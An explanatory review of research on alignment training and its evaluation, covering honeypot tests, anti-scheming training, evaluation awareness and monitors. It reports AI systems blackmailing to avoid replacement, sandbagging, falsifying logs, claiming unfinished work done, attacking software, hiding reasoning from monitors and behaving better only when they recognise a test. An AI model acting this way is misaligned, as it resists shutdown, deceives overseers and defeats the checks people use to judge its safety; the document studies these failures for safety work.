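Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR was the only model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning to show robust gains across tests. LIMR and Oat-Zero scored clearly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. But LIMR scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and about 1 point lower on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues call overfitting to the older test. Contamination may also contribute, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 questions and none of the AIME 2025 questions.

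Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.9% on MATH-500, higher than both LIMR and Oat-Zero. A study that tests only against the base model omits this comparison, which a developer choosing a model would want.

OpenThinker's gains held on both years' questions. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, and most models trained this way held up well. Reinforcement learning can also produce gains that hold up, as it did for DeepScaleR and for Open Reasoner Zero, another model in the re-evaluation.

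The ten runs were repeated tests of one released copy of each model, so the averages don't show whether training a model again would produce an equally good one.

### Sham training in alignment studies

These experiments concern mathematics, but alignment studies can go wrong in the same ways. A model might score higher on an honesty test because training taught it the expected answer format, or brought out a cautious style it already had. A sham version of the training would reveal this. The right sham depends on the method:

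- For preference training, researchers can choose at random which answer in each pair counts as better.
- For supervised fine-tuning, they can use the same number of ordinary conversations, in the same format, without the content that is supposed to improve behaviour.
- For output correction, they can have the corrector reword answers without trying to improve them.

Each model family needs its own sham, since random rewards affected Qwen and Llama so differently. In this invented example, the same honesty training seems to work three times as well on Family A:

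| | Untrained | Sham training | Real training | Gain over untrained | Gain over sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 60% | 68% | 72% | +12 | +4 |
| Family B | 60% | 59% | 64% | +4 | +5 |

Compared with the sham, the training has about the same effect on both families. Most of Family A's apparent gain would have come from almost any fine-tuning. The families should also have different pretraining data, because models that share it tend to respond to training in similar ways.

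Researchers need several training runs of both the real and the sham version. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With one run of each version, the difference in scores has a standard error of √2 × 5 ≈ 7.1 points, even on a test with unlimited questions. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference in average scores falls to 3.2 points.

For a fair comparison, researchers can try the same prompts and settings on the trained and untrained models, choose the best for each using separate tuning questions, and then run both models on the held-out test. If a better prompt improves the untrained model as much as training does, the training may be unnecessary.

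Testing three model families, with three real and three sham runs each, would require 18 training runs. One of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, so the study would occupy the same machine for about 18 days, which is practical for the small models used in most academic work.

Some alignment studies from 2026 already use parts of this design. Kaplan used model versions trained only on correct medical advice as a sham control in two model families. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used three training runs for each human-proposed method.

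## Training on the test scenario and training on ethical advice

A sham control can show that a gain comes from the content of the training, but not how far the gain extends beyond situations like the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude against one kind of misconduct in two ways, using near-copies of the test and ethical advice to users, so their results can be used to compare how far each gain extended.

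### An agent about to be replaced

In the tests, the model works as an agent for a fictional organisation. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation, gives it a goal. It then reads emails and can act on them. In the blackmail scenario, the emails reveal that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI system. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs in one version of this scenario. In the other two scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Such tests are called honeypots because they offer a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

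The researchers also ran a broader automated audit as a held-out test. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the model underlying one of them. Anthropic had finished pretraining both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

### Two routes from 22% to about 1%

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that, like the honeypots, combined a strong goal with an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI turned down the opportunity and trained the model on those. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the test.

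They then changed how they produced the answers. The model wrote them with an extra instruction to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to answer that way unprompted. The rate fell to about 3%.

Two transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the instruction, an AI that inspects ships' propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system, but spends most of its analysis on how the rival's success would affect its own goals. In the other, an AI that could falsify performance data lists its ethical obligations and looks for a proper channel for its complaint.

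| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone. The comparison supports this but does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instruction also changed the attitude in the answers, for example by making them more deferential to humans. The number of examples does not explain the difference, since the results were similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

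In the last row of the table, 3 million tokens of ethical advice did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model had the best overall result on the audit. This is the more surprising result because the advice data is less like the honeypots. In one conversation, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, says that the grid's operators and leadership should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude has no tools in this conversation and is not about to be replaced.

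An ablation, which removes one step of a procedure to see how much it contributed, showed that the benefit depended on rewriting the answers. Claude had drafted and revised each question, answered it with an extra instruction, and then rewritten the answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave and why. Without the question revision, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full procedure. Without the answer rewriting, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Training on unfamiliar questions was therefore not enough without carefully written answers.

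### How training near the test spoils it

A honeypot test covers a few situations, and developers use it to judge many others. This works as long as nothing in training singles out the tested situations. The figures below are invented:

| | Misconduct on the test | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| After training on near-copies of the test | 1% | 18% |
| After training on advice | 1% | 5% |

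Before training, the test result accurately indicates how the model behaves in the other situations. Afterwards, a developer who sees only the test can't distinguish the second row from the third. If a later change to the model then raised misconduct elsewhere to 40%, the test might still show 1%, although it would have detected the problem before training.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar result. Its blackmail rate was near zero after Anthropic trained it on the synthetic honeypots, but in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

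The same problem affects one of the main results that Kutasov and colleagues report, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was the other released model that Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, so its score is not a held-out result. Descriptions of the scenario may also be in the training data of models pretrained after Anthropic published it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better only on that test.

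The advice data differ from the test in almost every aspect of format but share its subject, so it is debatable how different the two really are. To generate the data, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the failure they were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for principles relevant to it. Many users in the data could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, which is also the moral problem in the honeypots. The advice set therefore shows transfer from talking about a problem to acting well when faced with it. It is weaker evidence of transfer to moral problems that nobody had in mind, and for those the audit matters more than the honeypots.

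### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct came from gaps in safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, its safety data was mostly ordinary chat without tool use. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. A result from the research sabotage test supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

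If that is right, changing the model's training texts should help. Kutasov and colleagues had language models write documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on these texts and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. Training on a large collection that emphasised the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The 65% starting rate is far above the 22% in the earlier experiments because it comes from a different model with less safety training, and it covers blackmail only.

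They tested whether the documents did more than teach the model to recite the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But the models gave different descriptions of Claude's beliefs when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so the training had not fully carried over to how they described themselves.

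The documents' effect also persisted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned remained so. In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of tools to harmlessness training without changing the users' requests. The tools were never needed, but the model improved faster on the honeypots. The gain was small but significant, and it suggests that training can fail to carry over simply because the test looks superficially different from the training data.

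Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. Their honeypots and audit cover a limited set of failures, so a score of 0% does not rule out harmful action elsewhere. They also tried many versions of their datasets, so the best results may be partly due to chance (the winner's curse). And since they developed everything with Anthropic's own models, tests and training software, another laboratory might need details they did not think to record to reproduce the work.

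### A trial on open models

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to models from other companies. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave, as the constitution does for Claude. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss the spec. It is then fine-tuned on example conversations.

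A toy experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues shows why the documents could matter. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so the documents determined which value each copy applied in other areas.

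The safety experiment used a spec on self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning conversations were short and involved no tools. In the test, the model acted as a company's email agent. It discovered that it might be replaced, and it could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misconduct | Qwen3-32B: misconduct |
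|---|---|---|
| Before these methods | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

These are averages over four training runs with different random seeds. The advantage over conversations alone is 43 points for Qwen2.5-32B but only 7 for Qwen3-32B. With enough example conversations, the two methods ended up about equally close to zero on Qwen3-32B, but that result comes from one seed, and the test was by then too easy to separate them.

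Li, Wichers and colleagues also ran a better controlled test of whether reasons help. They wrote three specs with the same five rules and used the same amount of training data for each. One spec had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added enough detailed sub-rules to match the length of the version with reasons. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how often a model twisted its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the reasons. In Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The reasons therefore helped more than extra detail alone, at least with this kind of excuse.

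This is good evidence that the method works on models other than Claude. It is not an independent replication, because Kutasov was one of the project's supervisors and the work was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The evidence is also limited because both models in the safety experiment are from the Qwen family, which responded differently from Llama and OLMo when trained with random rewards. Another limit is that a spec about accepting one's own replacement is close in subject to a test about being replaced.

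### Similar documents with little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs face a choice and act well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that act badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

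On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the three copies of the model ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

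The documents about bad AIs serve as a control, like the sham training described earlier. They improved results on the chat tests about as much as the documents about good AIs did, so OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model. On the blackmail test, however, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better. Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

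Kutasov and colleagues' largest collections were similar in size to OpenAI's, so the amount of text can't explain the contrast with Anthropic's results. The training that followed the documents may matter more. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents alone achieved much less than documents followed by conversations that put the spec into practice, and OpenAI's models weren't trained on such conversations. But Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail to 19% with only generic conversations after the documents, so this explanation is incomplete. Their documents also discussed one particular character and its principles at length, while OpenAI used a published set of fictional scenarios. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time in the same model.

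### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found broad gains from a different method (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. The conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A baseline model received the same amount of training without them.

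The new model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for running many tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

To test transfer more strictly, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, then tested it on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. Four of the results appear here, with higher scores meaning better behaviour:

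| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on health only | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 | Yes |
| Questions about its own goals and behaviour | 94.0 | 98.3 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 | No |

Jagadeesh and colleagues think the transfer likely happens because different tasks depend on the same tendencies in a model. For example, a conversation about curcumin and Crohn's disease has little in common with a coding task whose tests a model can't pass honestly, but both may depend on a tendency to be honest.

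Their best control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, while rewarding good traits produced significant gains on seven. The gains therefore depended on which answers the training rewarded, and the content of the conversations was not enough to produce them. In the random-reward experiments on Qwen, the gains did not depend on this.

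The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. These refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused.

The gain was also smaller on realistic material, averaging 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic. The average over all 53 evaluations was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better when a prompt looked like a test. Either way, 3.6 points is probably the better estimate of the improvement users would notice.

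In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see whether its good behaviour would last. Its general misalignment score fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. This baseline was less suitable because, as they acknowledge, the difference might come from the rewards for good traits or from reinforcement learning of any kind.

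The plotted error bars show only the uncertainty from sampling within each evaluation, not how much the results would vary if OpenAI trained the models again. A score of 44 to 9 would have a p-value of about one in a million if the evaluations were independent, but they all compare the same two trained models, so an unusually poor baseline run would affect many of them at once.

### A less favourable view from inside Anthropic

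In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cited recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

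This is a general judgement, without a rate to compare with the 22% and the 1%. It still deserves weight, because the team investigates failures in Anthropic's newest models, while the published experiments used models from 2025. Kutasov and colleagues also had failures. Neither 10,000 examples of good behaviour nor the advice data, before Claude rewrote the answers, changed the test score much. They published the methods that worked after trying many that did not. If most attempts generalise poorly and a few generalise well, both accounts are accurate, and a developer needs some way to tell whether a new training set will generalise well.

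### Predicting the reach of training in advance

One approach is to look at how a model represents the training data before training on it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this with harmful training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

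They recorded the original model's internal activity on each training prompt and averaged it to find the centre of the training set. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that centre. After the harmful training, a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73. It was −0.07 for the models before harmful training, so the prompts alone did not explain the pattern.

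The correlation of −0.73 makes prediction look easier than it is, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes most of the noise in individual answers. It also comes from the layer of each model with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the pattern too. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at only 0.60. In three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful reply. The nearer prompts in the insecure code dataset were not more open-ended, and that dataset still showed the effect.

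The format of the training data mattered as well as its subject. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The change cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that merely mentioning tools in the training data improved behaviour in tests with tools.

Good training may not follow the same rule. The fading effect of OpenAI's documents is consistent with that rule, but the 26-point gain on coding tasks from training on health conversations looks like an exception. Measuring the distance between those conversations and the coding tasks inside the model would show whether they were as far apart as they seem to a human reader.

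Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on one good value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then measured the effect on 66 values in scenarios where two of them conflict. If a model acts on a value more often after training, its score is the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a rise from 60% to 80% of scenarios scores 0.5. If it acts on the value less often, its score is the share of the original rate it lost, with a minus sign, so a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

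They then tried to predict these scores from how similar two values were before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing examples of behaviour for and against each value worked better, and the best methods, which used the model's internal activity on such examples, reached 0.45. A similarity measure could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect fairness more than training on fairness affects honesty.

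A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so it could help a developer decide which side effects to test for first, but it is too weak to replace the tests. People usually judge whether a test is "far" from the training data by comparing what the two are about, and the near-zero result for descriptions suggests that this shortcut can mislead. The similarities between values were much alike across the four models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so the values that move together in one model may be a fair first guess for another, though all four models came from just two families, Qwen and OLMo.

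## Anti-scheming training and models that recognise a test

Developers have to test how far the effects of training reach, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. The problem is most serious for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, because a scheming model would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme, then examined whether the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

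### A thirtyfold fall in covert actions

Scheming is hard to observe directly, so Schoen and colleagues measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. A later study from OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), describes several of their test environments:

- An agent records values that exceed a required limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty.
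- A model answers test questions after learning that a high score will lead developers to remove some of its abilities.
- A model fills in a private survey about its future powers, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will refuse upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.
- An agent gets a programming task that can't be done and can claim to have finished it.

The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The principles used here forbade covert actions and deception, and required the model to raise conflicts openly with people. The model first answers requests with the principles in its prompt, reasoning in writing about which ones apply. Developers then delete the principles from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and answers, much as Kutasov and colleagues deleted their extra instruction. Finally,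 they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader model that is given the principles.

Schoen and colleagues tested the trained models on 26 evaluations that differed in kind from the training data and included more than 180 environments. The average rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The remaining failures still matter, because a single covert action could do serious damage. An average of 0.4% over 26 evaluations would also fit a rate of 10% on one and zero on the rest. In a harder test, Schoen and colleagues applied the anti-scheming training to a model they had already trained to pursue a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, but a further deliberate search for failures still found misbehaviour.

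### A gain from awareness alone

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses the term only to describe how much a model's outputs depend on cues that suggest an evaluation.

If training makes a model more likely to notice a test, its score can improve without any change in how it behaves when it doesn't notice one. In this invented example, a model faces the same 1,000 scenarios before and after training. Both times, it acts covertly in 20% of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does.

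| | Covert actions when aware | Covert actions when unaware | Covert actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 of 100 | 180 of 900 (20%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| After training | 0 of 600 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

If every scenario carries the same risk, the trained version does better on about 166 scenarios and worse on about 66. McNemar's test then gives a p-value below one in a billion. The trained version does behave better in the test, but in use, with no test to recognise, the model would act covertly 20% of the time both before and after training.

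Schoen and colleagues found that their trained models more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. To see whether this affected behaviour, they altered the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it did not. They concluded that awareness of being tested might explain at least part of the improvement.

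For awareness alone to bring o3's rate of covert action from 13% down to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognise the test in at least 97% of runs and never act covertly when it did. That is demanding, but a newer model could come close. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 26.8% of runs on a set of scheming tests. When they asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify the transcripts, the copies labelled 99.99% of them as tests. A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge unprompted, so the share of runs that awareness affects could lie anywhere between these two figures.

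Models can also become more aware of being tested without anti-scheming training. OpenAI's metagaming study examined part of o3's original training, a stage of reinforcement learning on capabilities that came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. A developer who compares two releases of a model may therefore credit the safety training with a gain that came from awareness learned at another stage.

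The same study tracked metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. Between the end of that stage and the release of o3, a period that included alignment training, the results moved in different directions:

| Environment | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

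The apparent complete success in the first row has two possible explanations, and OpenAI could not yet tell which was right. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the second row, more reasoning about oversight accompanied worse behaviour, so awareness doesn't always make a model look better.

### Dropping the runs that mention a test

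An obvious check is to compare only the runs in which the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test. This would work in the invented example above, where the rate among unaware runs is 20% both before and after training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a paired comparison on 54,218 tasks from employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each continued every task from the same point. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. Even if the monitor never flagged both models on the same task, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol.

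When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The size of the gain also suggests that awareness was not the main cause. If risk were spread evenly over the tasks and awareness removed all of it, the extra 6.8 points of awareness would have cut the flags by only about 7%. A more worrying possibility is that some of the fall may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because it relies on the models' written reasoning and Astra's is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

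Leaving out runs that mention a test can itself create a false gain. Suppose a model acts covertly in 35% of 500 blatant scenarios and 5% of 500 subtle ones, an average of 20%. After training, it behaves exactly as before when it doesn't recognise a test, but it now recognises 400 of the blatant scenarios as tests, and those runs are left out. In the remaining 600, it acts covertly in about 35 blatant scenarios and 25 subtle ones, or 10%. The rate has halved only because most of the blatant scenarios were left out.

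OpenAI's approach avoids this error because both models face the same remaining tasks, but it can't remove selection within a task. A model weighing a covert action has more reason to consider whether it is being watched, so the runs that mention a test may be the ones in which it was most likely to act covertly. Dropping them would then make the model look safer than it is. Schoen and colleagues avoided this selection by changing the model's awareness experimentally, but edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write itself.

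The filter also misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this unstated awareness in six open models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that partly separated test questions from real users' messages, and compared it with what the models wrote in response to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. In every model, at most 6.1% of outputs showed any sign of awareness. Prompts that looked more like tests along the internal direction were hardly more likely to produce those outputs, and the correlation was below 0.19 in every model.

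This suggests that silent awareness is common, though the internal measure may have been crude. For four of the six models, a random direction correlated with the written signs at least as well as the measure did. The measured direction has some connection with what models write, because artificially pushing the activity towards the "test" side made several of them mention evaluation more often. In two Olmo models whose developers released every training stage, both the internal signal and the written signs increased after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

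### Awareness in newer models

Models are getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and for each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored highest.

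Such scores depend on how researchers collect the transcripts. In a separate comparison of six models, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts of real use as less test-like than the other models', and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variance in the ratings. A study that takes its tests and its real conversations from different models therefore partly measures the differences between those models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues selected the questions separately for each model, because questions that brought out one model's ability could leave another near chance.

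Developers' reports describe the same difficulty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, describes such awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model clearly recognised all three (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku 4.5's perfect score on the blackmail test is weaker evidence of alignment because the model recognised the scenario and had been trained on similar ones.

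Apollo Research reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

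Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In OpenAI's account of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity exercises (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered whether the environment was simulated. The 12% rate overstates the danger if Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, but it could be about right if Astra would reach the same conclusion in a real system. AISI was still running experiments to find out.

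### Testing behaviour in realistic use

One response is to build tests that models can't tell from ordinary work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated an AI research assistant inside Anthropic and gave four models opportunities to sabotage safety research. The simulation copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When it ran ordinary tasks taken from real use, the best model could tell the two apart only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

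The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, even in the same simulation, because models rarely get a convenient opportunity to sabotage safety research in ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of runs with reasoning, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

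Their software introduces another selection problem. When the tested model mentions being evaluated, the model running the test can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. The final branch is therefore less likely to contain such remarks, even if the tested model recognised the test earlier. To account for this, Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the final branch, any branch and the average over branches.

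Williams and colleagues instead take the beginning of a past conversation between a user and ChatGPT and have the new model write the next reply, so the prompt contains few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of these simulated replies and 0.018% of replies in real use, compared with 26.8% on scheming tests.

This method also produces forecasts that developers can check after release. Williams and colleagues looked at types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts of exact rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, which was 21 times as common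 as predicted.

Replaying conversations is better for detecting common failures than scheming. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, and old conversations may contain none of the situations that would tempt a more capable model. Outside researchers also lack access to companies' private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and its estimates were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of failure most connected with agents, such as lying about the use of tools.

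### Whether gains last through further training

Developers keep updating models after alignment training, and customers fine-tune them for their own tasks. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how this further training affects behaviour it isn't meant to change. They trained four open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics or programming, then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including honesty, refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of correction. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

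| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change (points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Results that shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Results equivalent to the original | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Each result is one model's score on one measure, averaged over the two training subjects. After supervised fine-tuning, 28 scores went up and 30 went down, with changes from −26 to +18 points. Averaging gains and losses together would have hidden most of these changes. Safety and acceptance of human control were among the areas that changed most.

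Stopping the training early would not have prevented the changes, because many had already appeared by the time the models had learned the task. A penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs helped more. In tests on two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points, though it also reduced improvements.

Elcock and colleagues used an equivalence margin of 5 points, which is reasonable for a score near 60% but would be far too wide for covert actions. A rise from 0.4% to 5% would count as equivalent, although it would undo more than a third of the improvement in o3. Their experiments also began with ordinary instruction-tuned models, so they don't show how well anti-scheming training would survive.

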